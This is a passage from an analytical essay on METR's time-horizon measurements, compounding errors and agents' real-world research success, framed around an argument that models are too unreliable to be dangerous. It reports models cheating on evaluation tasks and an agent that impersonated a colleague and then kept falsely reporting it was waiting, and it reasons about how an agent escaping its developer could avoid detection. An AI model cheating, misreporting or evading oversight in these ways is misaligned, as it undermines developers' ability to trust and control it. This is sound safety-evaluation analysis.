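In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus cites this lack of reliability as his main reply to people alarmed by the result for Mythos Preview. The forecaster Peter Wildeford had worried that the model had "broken" METR's graph, because researchers could no longer find the limit of its abilities. Marcus answers that this is true only at an arbitrary success rate of 50%, and that the same tasks leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He adds that a software engineer may oversee projects that last months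 or years, so tasks of a day or two are a small part of the job.

Marcus is right that METR's suite can still distinguish strong models at 80%. But the 80% horizons are also sensitive to the method. Barry found that reasonable alternatives to METR's curve could double them for recent models. Barry also found that leaving out the tasks with public solutions changed the 80% horizons more than the 50% horizons, and lowered the 80% horizons of most recent models.

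How reassuring low reliability is also depends on the threat. An agent with only one chance to carry out a plan needs a high success rate, but a much lower rate may be enough for an agent that can fail unnoticed and try something else. Marcus also attributes much of the recent improvement to tools such as code interpreters and verification software, and less to the models themselves. That distinction matters for predicting where progress will come from, but little for the risk from agents, which have tools by definition.

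### Why METR's task suite ran out

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest problems, so METR had little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. METR had never had many problems that hard. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less. TH1.1 has more long tasks, but none above 30 hours.

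METR enlarged the suite partly to deal with this. On the original tasks, the top of Opus 4.5's interval was more than four times its central estimate, and adding long tasks made the intervals for recent models much narrower. METR released TH1.1 on 29 January 2026. But when it added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, the top of that model's interval was five and a half times its central estimate. Lee quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

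One of Barry's tests shows how little the suite constrained the result. He added random errors to the task lengths, then estimated how Opus 4.6's success rate changed with task length, using a method that assumes no particular curve shape. In some trials, the estimated success rate stayed above 50% even for the longest tasks in the suite, so the method gave no horizon.

METR added Mythos Preview in May and described its horizon as at least 16 hours. METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so the true horizon could be 20 hours or several times that.

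An inability argument needs an upper bound on what a model can do. METR's verdict on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max relied on a ceiling of 20 hours for April 2026. METR set that ceiling for OpenAI's models, so results from Anthropic's models do not disprove it. But by May, the interval around one leading model's time horizon reached 66 hours, and another's horizon was estimated to be at least 16 hours. The task suite could no longer have shown that any company's leading model was below 20 hours.

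The problem was worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting successful cheating as legitimate had only about doubled the horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whereas the highest of the three values in the table for GPT-5.6 Sol is about 24 times the lowest.

A gap that large is possible because so few tasks determine the upper part of the curve. If a model cheats on many of the long tasks, it appears either to fail them or to succeed on almost every task, depending on how cheating is scored. In the second case, the curve reaches 50% only at task lengths far beyond the data. A horizon of 270 hours is nine times as long as the longest task in TH1.1, so it must be an extrapolation from the model's results on shorter tasks.

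The low value is imperfect too, because counting runs with cheating as failures may understate the model's ability. METR did not find out whether the model could have completed those tasks without cheating.

### How far off the levels could be

Barry considers the mix of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, so the kinds of task that are common at a given length strongly influence the result. For example, Opus 4.6's horizon drops by 40% without the public tasks, almost entirely because of four RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in between none and half of its runs on each of these problems, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in at least 86%.

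The choice of curve has a smaller effect. Barry tried curves that give every model the same slope, curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks, and several that assume no fixed shape. Across these, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of 2. He tested each curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitting the curve to the rest, and comparing its predictions with the results on the missing family. The curve with a common slope predicted best, though several others came close. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of just over an hour and a half, so METR's standard curve may overstate the model's ability on long tasks and understate its reliability on short ones.

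Errors in the task lengths are harder to correct, because nobody knows the true lengths. Barry therefore added more error and measured how the horizon changed. At each level of added error, he made 200 altered copies of the data and fitted the curve to each. He then extended the trend backwards to estimate the horizon with no error. Adding as much error as the data already contain raised the horizon of Opus 4.6 by more than half on average. Removing the existing error should therefore lower it by about a third, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. Leaving out the public tasks as well lowers the estimate to 5 hours 20 minutes.

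Barry warns against relying on these adjusted numbers. When the added error matched the existing error, the trials ranged from no effect to an increase of 150%, and extrapolating beyond the data is always risky. Still, most of the changes he tried lowered the 50% horizon. Judging by his corrections, 12 hours is probably a little too high as the middle of the plausible range for Opus 4.6.

His analysis left out one correction that works in the opposite direction. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous LessWrong reanalysis from 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) took account of the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, and this raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%.

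Applying that increase to Barry's 7 hours 38 minutes would bring Opus 4.6 back up to between about 9 hours 45 minutes and 11 hours 15 minutes, close to METR's published figure. This is only a rough check, because the two analyses use different methods and neither author designed them to be combined. But it suggests that the known biases partly cancel out, which would be a reason to be suspicious of estimates that correct for only some of them.

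ErnestScribbler also included the uncertainty in the human times when calculating the final results, which made the models' intervals 14% wider. The increase is small because the calculation assumes that errors on different tasks are mostly unrelated. An error that affected all the human times in the same direction would matter far more. If METR's contractors were consistently slower or faster than the people one wants to compare the models with, by as much as individuals typically differ from one another, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's horizon could then be anywhere from about 5 to about 28 hours.

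Barry's estimate of how much individuals differ is almost the same, a factor of about 2.2, but both analyses use METR's data, so neither independently confirms the other. Neither author shows that the contractors as a group were slow or fast by that factor.

An error of this kind would hardly change the doubling time, which moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. But it does change the meaning of a fixed limit such as METR's 20-hour ceiling, which could correspond to 9 hours of one person's work or 46 hours of another's. A claim that some catastrophe requires "weeks" of skilled work is at least as vague. If a model's horizon and the task length that a threat model requires differ by only a factor of two or three, the gap is therefore too small to support a conclusion. A twentyfold gap would be large enough despite all of these errors, provided that the tasks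 were of the right kind.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one further bias and asks METR for the data to do so. Stronger people may have taken on the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional. METR would then be underestimating the best models by more than the weaker ones. ErnestScribbler discloses that AI wrote practically all the code behind the post, but the code is public, so others can check it.

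### Longer and more open-ended tasks

METR's update of 20 November 2026 added the TH2 tasks, which would take a person up to 200 hours and are often more open-ended than the old ones. Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure", and one obvious reason is the time that human comparisons take. METR already lacked human times for most of the longest tasks in TH1.1, and a single attempt at one of the longest new tasks would take a skilled professional five working weeks.

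In October, Nguyen and Fithian had recommended reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which show whether longer tasks are harder for models. They thought this was especially important as researchers extend the method to longer tasks. METR's update includes an appendix of diagnostics.

The weaker results in the update came from tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America describes two, which METR chose for their relevance to automating AI research. In the evaluation-design task, METR's researchers found none of the models' designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

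The evaluation-design task is particularly informative because designing evaluations is what METR itself does. Running an existing evaluation is mostly a software task, and an agent can see whether the program works. Designing a new one requires deciding what is worth measuring and whether a high score would mean anything. An agent can get both wrong and still produce a complete, working evaluation, and no automatic check will detect the mistakes.

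The models have nevertheless improved at this task. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", whereas the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A model can be above the bar even though none of its designs was useful, presumably because the bar is lower than the standard METR's staff would require to adopt a design. A weakness that shrinks this much in a year is poor evidence that models will remain incapable.

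The gap is partly due to how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check each answer. It is much harder to apply when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to appear, as when a researcher chooses a new direction. METR's older suite contains only tasks that a program can score, so it tests models on the kind of work where this training is most effective. The time horizons measured on it probably overstate what the same models can do in other kinds of work. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite.

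People disagree about how to interpret this difference. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is about to join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But he said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR can say that the models are worse at judgement than at coding, but it has no comparable number for how much worse, because it has so few tasks of this kind and people have to score each result.

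The inability argument assumes that current models fail at most long tasks. These results show that this no longer holds for verifiable software tasks the length of a working day, since the best models of early 2026 succeed at more than half of them. The assumption still looks right for work that requires judgement, but the evidence comes from a small number of tasks and the models are getting better at them.

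### Other kinds of work

Judgement is only one way that work can differ from METR's software tasks. METR has estimated horizons in several other domains and found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, so a model could have a horizon of days in one occupation and minutes in another. Marcus's example is watching a two-hour film that nobody has seen before and discussing its plot sensibly. A person could do this in a few hours, but Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon for software is no evidence that it could do the same.

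If horizons for operating a computer by sight were still 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a model with a 12-hour software horizon would have a computer-use horizon of 7 to 18 minutes. That ratio comes from earlier models and may have changed. By contrast, estimates from early 2026 based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, gave horizons almost four times as long as METR's.

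This unevenness makes it hard to compare a single time horizon with a threat model that involves several kinds of work. An agent trying to survive outside its developer's control would need to write software, earn money, deal with people and avoid attention. The weakest of these skills would limit the whole plan if every skill were indispensable, but an agent can often choose a route that avoids its weaknesses. For example, it can send commands directly to a server instead of finding the right button on a screen, and it can pay a person to do what it cannot do.

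METR's tasks cover software engineering, machine learning and hacking, so its horizons are most relevant to threat models that depend mainly on those skills. They apply fairly directly to the engineering side of AI research and to breaking into computer systems. None of the tasks in the original suite involved dealing with other people, so a software horizon of 12 or 16 hours is very weak evidence of how long an agent could keep up a fraud.

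## Do small errors compound over long tasks?

The third premise of the inability argument is that errors accumulate, so a long enough series of actions will probably contain a mistake that ruins the whole task. METR needs a theory like this to judge projects longer than any task it has set.

### The arithmetic

Suppose a task has *n* steps, the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and it can never repair a mistake. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *pⁿ*. Setting this equal to a success rate *s* and taking logarithms gives the longest chain the agent can complete at that rate:

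$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task and an 80% chance of completing a 22-step task. At 99.9%, the same chances apply to tasks of 693 and 223 steps. When error rates are small, the task length an agent can complete at a given success rate is inversely proportional to its error rate, so cutting errors to a tenth allows tasks about ten times as long.

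Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used this formula to argue against language models in general. These models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the text so far. On a slide for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) assumed that every token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of *n* tokens is then correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. He concluded that autoregressive models "are doomed" without a major redesign, and PPC Land reports that he repeated this at a New York University seminar in September 2025.

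*Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026), a post on a Stanford computer science site, accepts the algebra but asks whether errors in real systems are independent and unrecoverable. LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*. In the same interview, the host, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model might correct itself as it goes.

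LeCun's assumptions are hard to believe for single tokens. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, the formula implies a fatal error only about once in 144,000 tokens. Models surely write a poor token more often than that, so most poor tokens can't be fatal. The assumptions are more plausible for an agent's actions, since some, such as deleting a file or sending a message, can be impossible to undo.

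### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same reasoning to METR's data in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He borrowed the idea of a hazard rate from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last before they fail. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given that nothing has gone wrong yet. Ord proposed that an agent's hazard rate is constant for every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then decays as radioactive atoms do, and the 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life:

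$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Here *S*(*t*) is the chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The result is the same whether an hour's work counts as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row, so there is no need to define a "step".

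The half-life also determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 times the 50% horizon, or about a third of it. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. If developers halve the hazard rate, all these horizons double, which would explain why METR found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80%.

Ord judged that this curve, with only one adjustable number, fitted METR's early results about as well as METR's logistic curve, which has two, though he had not made a formal statistical comparison. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

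The predicted 80% horizons were roughly right for the best model he had, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they are much too long for later ones:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted from the half-life | METR's estimate of the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | about 1 h 10 min |

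Part of the gap exists because METR's curves are too flat, especially in the first three rows, which predate its March 2026 correction. Using the common slope that predicted best in Barry's analysis for METR shrinks the gap for Opus 4.6 from more than threefold to less than twofold. So the half-life model is wrong about reliability on short tasks, though probably by less than the table suggests.

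On long tasks, the half-life model errs in the opposite direction. A 40-hour task is 8.3 half-lives for Opus 4.5, which gives a success rate of 0.3%, whereas METR's logistic curve gives 22%. Both numbers are extrapolations from shorter tasks.

In January 2026 the half-life model faced a more formal test. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change as a task goes on. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is

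$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

When κ is 1, this is the half-life model. When κ is below 1, the hazard falls with time, so an agent that has survived the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. METR's human contractors had a value of about 0.37. Each generation of models improved on the last by having a lower hazard throughout the task, with no clear change in κ.

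In February 2026, Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. He warned that the data were insufficient to determine which curve should replace it. The Weibull and logistic curves fit about equally well, each doing better for seven of the models Hamilton compared, but they diverge for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. The next table shows the difference for a model with Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The Weibull column uses a κ of 0.6, which Ord considers typical, rather than a value fitted to Opus 4.5.

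| Human task time | Half-life | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 87% | 76% | 71% |
| 8 hours | 32% | 39% | 43% |
| 20 hours | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 40 hours | 0.3% | 8% | 22% |
| 167 hours (a month of work) | 1 in 27 billion | 0.3% | 11% |

The choice of curve hardly changes the predicted chance of success for a day's work, but for a month's work it determines whether success is practically impossible or only unlikely. The strong form of the third premise requires it to be practically impossible.

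### Hard tasks and hard hours

Hamilton read the falling hazard as a reassuring sign that long-running agents improve as they overcome problems, rather than accumulating errors and getting worse. But the hazard could also fall without any improvement, because some tasks may be harder than others of the same length.

An agent might have a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 100 hours on the rest. It would then succeed on 75% of one-hour tasks, 47% of ten-hour tasks and 38% of 40-hour tasks. Anyone who saw only the 75% and assumed a single half-life would predict success on about one 40-hour task in 100,000. The hazard is constant within every task, but the overall success curve flattens because the agent fails almost all the hard tasks once they are a few hours long, so nearly all its successes beyond that length are on easy tasks.

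METR's results look somewhat like this. On most tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 either succeeded every time or failed every time, which would be very surprising if all tasks of that length were equally risky. Ord mentioned the possibility in a footnote to his original paper, and Zhao (2026) has since proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the curve alone can't rule it out. Whenever a logistic curve puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon or less, as METR's curves do for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards would produce exactly the same curve, and so would some mixture of tasks with rising hazards.

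Zhao gets around this by using METR's repeated runs of each agent on the same task. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind. The single two-hour success is more likely if the hazard falls as the agent works, because the second hour is then safer than the first, and less likely if the hazard rises. One can therefore compare how often two runs both succeed at a task of a given length with how often one run succeeds at a task twice as long.

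None of more than 600 overlapping estimates, which covered different models and methods, clearly showed a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's older data, the estimates pointed to a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs that METR had launched at different times. Results from the newer TH1.1 data were less consistent. Three of the five leading models for which Zhao could make the same comparison showed a rising hazard, but none of the ten leading models clearly did when Zhao used all pairs of runs and only tasks that METR had timed with people.

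These results depend on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, for example that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. The paper is also a recent single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code. Its more secure result is that Hamilton's curve does not show that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Even a rising hazard could mean either that errors compound within a task or that tasks that take people twice as long are more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao writes that researchers need to observe the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

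### Making the same task longer

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had already run an experiment of that kind. They wanted a task that could get longer without requiring more knowledge or better planning. They gave each model a dictionary that gave common five-letter words whole-number values between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its value and add it to a running total, so the hundredth turn required the same skill as the first.

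Seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answered without writing out any reasoning. All except the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by the fifteenth turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. If its accuracy had stayed at 99%, the formula says its chance would not have dropped that low until turn 69. Larger models kept going considerably longer than smaller ones, even when both were nearly perfect on a single step.

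Sinha and colleagues set out to learn why accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on. One possible cause was the growing length of the text that the model had to take into account. Another was the model's own earlier mistakes, because a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history that the model saw so that it contained a chosen share of wrong answers. With an entirely correct history, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect on their accuracy. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and using a larger model did not fix this. They call the effect self-conditioning. It is worse than the compounding in LeCun's formula, where an error ends the chain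 but does not make the next error more likely.

Reasoning removed the effect, at least in the models tested. Qwen3 models that think before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in their history was wrong as when every one was correct. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. For models without reasoning, removing earlier turns from the context also helped, but telling them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

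Sinha and colleagues then asked how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not get past six. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed more than 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the compounding formula, these lengths imply error rates of about one in 540 steps for Gemini, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 9,800 for GPT-5. On a test of single steps, Gemini would score 99.8% and GPT-5 99.99%, a difference that few people would notice but that lets GPT-5 do 18 times as many additions.

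The formula that LeCun used to argue that language models must fail also implies that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. The "illusion" in the paper's title is that such small gains mean progress is ending.

Adding numbers is much simpler than real tasks such as running a company or hiding from investigators, which offer many possible actions and more than one correct plan. Sinha and colleagues regard improvement on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. An agent with tools would also avoid the problem by writing a short program to do the sum. But the experiment weakens the reading of Zhao's result in which self-conditioning makes hazard rise with task length. The leading models in METR's data reason before they act, and reasoning removed self-conditioning in this experiment. If their hazard does rise with task length, the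 more likely cause is that longer tasks are disproportionately hard.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The running-total experiment counted any mistake as a failure, even if the model later corrected it. Real agents can often go back and fix their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but repairs nine out of ten before they do harm, only one step in a thousand makes the task fail. The agent then has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps, instead of 69 without repairs. It would improve by the same amount if it repaired nothing but made a tenth as many mistakes.

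Whether an agent can repair a mistake depends largely on whether it notices the mistake. When an agent writes a program that crashes, it sees the error message and tries again. An agent that could not recover from a failed repair would never finish debugging a complex system, which is METR's typical long task. The importance of noticing mistakes also fits the gap METR observed between work that is easy to verify and work that is not.

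Agents can fail to correct a mistake even when they have evidence of it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to find the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In 72% of the runs, evidence available to the agents contradicted the mistake before the run ended. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on that evidence. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of all the runs, but no response removed the error.

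In one reported run, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. Instead of looking him up, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent failed because it made a few bad decisions early and never checked them, not because small errors gradually built up.

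That pattern was common. Half of the original mistakes came in the first 18% of the run. If the hazard were constant and an agent had a 50% chance of failing each task, we would expect half of them in the first 42%. The early mistakes suggest that choosing a plan is riskier than carrying it out, although very hard tasks could produce the same pattern with a constant hazard. One limitation is that a language model traced the mistakes. Wang and colleagues also looked only at failures, so their figures don't show how often agents catch a mistake and go on to succeed.

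Other work from 2026 also suggests that a few decisions matter far more than the rest. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* examined runs of 20 to 200 steps. Invalid actions were the most common mistakes, but they mostly resulted from something earlier, and the mistakes that caused a run to fail were usually errors of reasoning or planning. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* analysed more than 3,100 runs and found that, as tasks grow, the main problems become faulty plans for parts of the task and forgetting what came earlier. If long tasks fail for different reasons than short ones, their failure rate cannot be calculated by compounding an error rate measured on short tasks.

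A survey, *The Horizon Gap* (2026), calls independent compounding a useful baseline to test against but not an established law. It finds that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which. This supports the inability argument less than steady decay would. Under steady decay, an evaluator could measure an agent's half-life on short tasks and calculate a negligible chance of success at a very long one. If outcomes instead depend on whether the agent starts with a sound plan and checks its work, some very long runs may succeed, and results on short tasks would be little help in estimating how many.

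### Where the formula still holds

Compounding is a real obstacle when mistakes can't be undone. An agent hiding from its developer could rewrite a faulty program, but it couldn't make an investigator forget a suspicious payment. If a plan needed 500 actions, each with a 0.5% chance of exposing the agent, it would stay hidden about 8% of the time. A single mistake is seldom so damaging in METR's tasks, so the slow decline of its logistic curves partly reflects chances to recover that such an agent would not have. For plans of this kind, success may fall more steeply with length than METR's curves imply, and the third premise is better supported.

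But this protection depends on the error rate not falling. If the risk per action fell from 0.5% to 0.05%, the agent would complete the same 500 actions undetected 78% of the time. An agent could also look for a plan with fewer steps that could expose it, or keep trying if no one noticed its failures. An evaluator who relies on compounding therefore has to estimate how many irreversible steps a particular plan contains and how often the agent gets them wrong, neither of which a time horizon measures.

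## Do agents do as well at real work as on test tasks?

METR assumed in its safety verdicts that agents do better in tests than in real work. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published internal figures supporting this. Their agents succeed at real research tasks much less often than benchmark results would suggest. The size of the gap is less certain, partly because the companies may measure task length differently from the tests.

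### OpenAI's records of its own research

In September 2026, OpenAI reported that coding agents' success rates on tasks given by its researchers had generally risen between January and July at several task lengths. An AI agent judged whether each task succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

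Some of these successes involved human help. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. An agent acting against its developer's wishes would have no such help, so the inability argument needs a measure of what agents can do alone.

In figures published on 18 November, OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. In September the company had announced that it now had an "automated research intern", a system that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By the November figures, agents without help still failed more than half of the tasks that would take a person half a day.

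The success rate also varied widely with the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's summary with others reported second-hand in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian technology site's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success rate of agents |
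|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference (running finished models) | 25% |

The order is surprising, because agents are supposed to be best at work a computer can check, yet several kinds of programming are near the bottom. Task length may explain some of this, since answering a question usually takes less time than writing infrastructure. The standard of success probably differs too, because inference code has to work inside a large existing system, where a mistake is likely to show, while a mediocre summary may be accepted without complaint. The table is therefore a poor guide to which skills agents lack.

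OpenAI also cautioned that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, as Infobae reported in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026). For example, if researchers gave agents equal numbers of monitoring and inference-coding tasks, the overall success rate would be 52%, based on the rates in the table. If three-quarters of the tasks were monitoring, it would be about 66%, even though the agents had not improved.

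The mix of tasks could instead have become harder, because researchers who trust their agents more may give them harder work. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer tasks than before. METR had a similar problem in a follow-up to its 2025 trial with software developers. Some developers refused to take part, or held back tasks they expected AI to speed up, because they might have had to do the work without it. METR concluded that the true speed-up was probably larger than in its raw data.

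Two features of OpenAI's method probably make its agents look better than they would across research as a whole. The September analysis covered only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, which leaves out much of the work that is hardest to judge. Researchers had also already chosen and described the tasks. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

The classifier is another source of doubt, because it is an AI system judging other AI systems. TechRadar reports that assignments can look complete but contain mistakes that need substantial correction, and some OpenAI researchers complained of "AI slop" that requires close review. The classifier could miss some of these mistakes.

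Even so, researchers value these agents highly. According to Infobae, OpenAI asked 28 researchers to choose between its latest internal model and a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. All but one chose the internal model. An agent that fails at half of its longer tasks can still be very useful to someone who can tell good work from bad and runs several agents at once, as most of OpenAI's researchers now do.

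### Sixteen minutes or nine hours?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the company figures to argue that METR's graph and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about real work. He puts the agents' 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The Google figure comes from a chart released with Google DeepMind's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, which is very similar to OpenAI's chart but covers only one period.

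To estimate horizons from benchmarks, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a general score for AI models from the research institute Epoch AI. Among the models METR had measured, a gain of about five ECI points corresponded to a doubling of the 80% horizon. Extending this rule of thumb gives a horizon of roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the one found there, and roughly six hours for Google, 41 times the one found there. Naam finds a larger error, of more than a hundredfold, in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025 in which AI soon automates its own development.

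He thinks this error arises because benchmark tasks must be ones a machine can mark as right or wrong, which favours clear-cut work over messier real jobs. He doesn't blame METR, which he says understands the problem and is working on better tests. But he argues the gap is growing, because the 80% horizon in OpenAI's work rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

Naam's 16 minutes is higher than the figure OpenAI's data give directly. He adjusted that figure upward because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and the agents' tools sometimes fail. The adjustment is reasonable, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to it.

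OpenAI's two October success rates show how sensitive the 80% horizon is to tasks that are bound to fail. If we place each rate at the midpoint of its range of task lengths on a logarithmic scale, a curve of METR's kind through both has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's number is partly luck, since this calculation makes no adjustment and extends the curve well below two hours. If one task in ten is bound to fail, the agent must succeed at 89% of the others to succeed at 80% overall. On a curve this flat, that cuts the 80% horizon by almost two-thirds and the 50% horizon by less than a third. METR tries to remove broken tasks from its suite, but nobody removes them from the requests that researchers type at work.

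The nine-hour figure is also uncertain because it is an extrapolation. Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, has the longest measured 80% horizon on Naam's version of METR's chart, at four hours. That is 15 times OpenAI's figure and about 27 times Google's. If the companies' newer models would do at least as well as Mythos Preview on METR's tasks, the real gaps are at least that large, but they may be well below 33 and 41 times.

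The remaining difference may depend largely on who the human is. METR's task lengths are based on how long a newcomer takes. OpenAI calls its lengths estimates of how long a person would take, and for a task from its own research, that person would most naturally be one of its own researchers. Naam acknowledges that the choice of person matters and says estimates of the difference run as high as tenfold. On the repairs to METR's own code, newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers.

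Applying that range to OpenAI's figures gives:

| Success rate | Horizon at OpenAI, in an insider's time | The same, in a newcomer's time | METR's measurement of Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 2 h 15 min | 11 to 40 h | at least 16 h |
| 80% | about 16 min | 1 h 20 min to 4 h 50 min | 4 h |

On this reading, METR's measurements and OpenAI's records don't clearly disagree, though the nine-hour extrapolation is still about two to seven times too high. The conversion is rough because it relies on a few repair jobs in one organisation's code, and it would be wrong if OpenAI's estimates already assume a person with little context. But it suggests that Naam's case is much stronger against people who extrapolate from ECI scores, or who treat METR's hours as an employee's hours, than against METR's data.

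The conversion also affects METR's 20-hour safety ceiling, which was set in a newcomer's hours. The same work might take someone who knows the project one to four hours, and OpenAI's agents now succeed at about half of such tasks. The agents are just as capable when their work is measured against a faster person, even though a figure of 16 minutes sounds far more reassuring than one of several hours.

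The right human comparison depends on the threat. An agent that tried to take over part of an AI company's research would have to keep up with the insiders around it, so Naam's figures are more relevant. For an agent trying to survive on rented computers, a newcomer is still the better comparison, since most people trying to trace it would also be newcomers at first.

### Work that has to satisfy a person

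Most of METR's tests check whether a program works. An employer or client usually wants more, and several studies have measured how often agents meet this higher standard.

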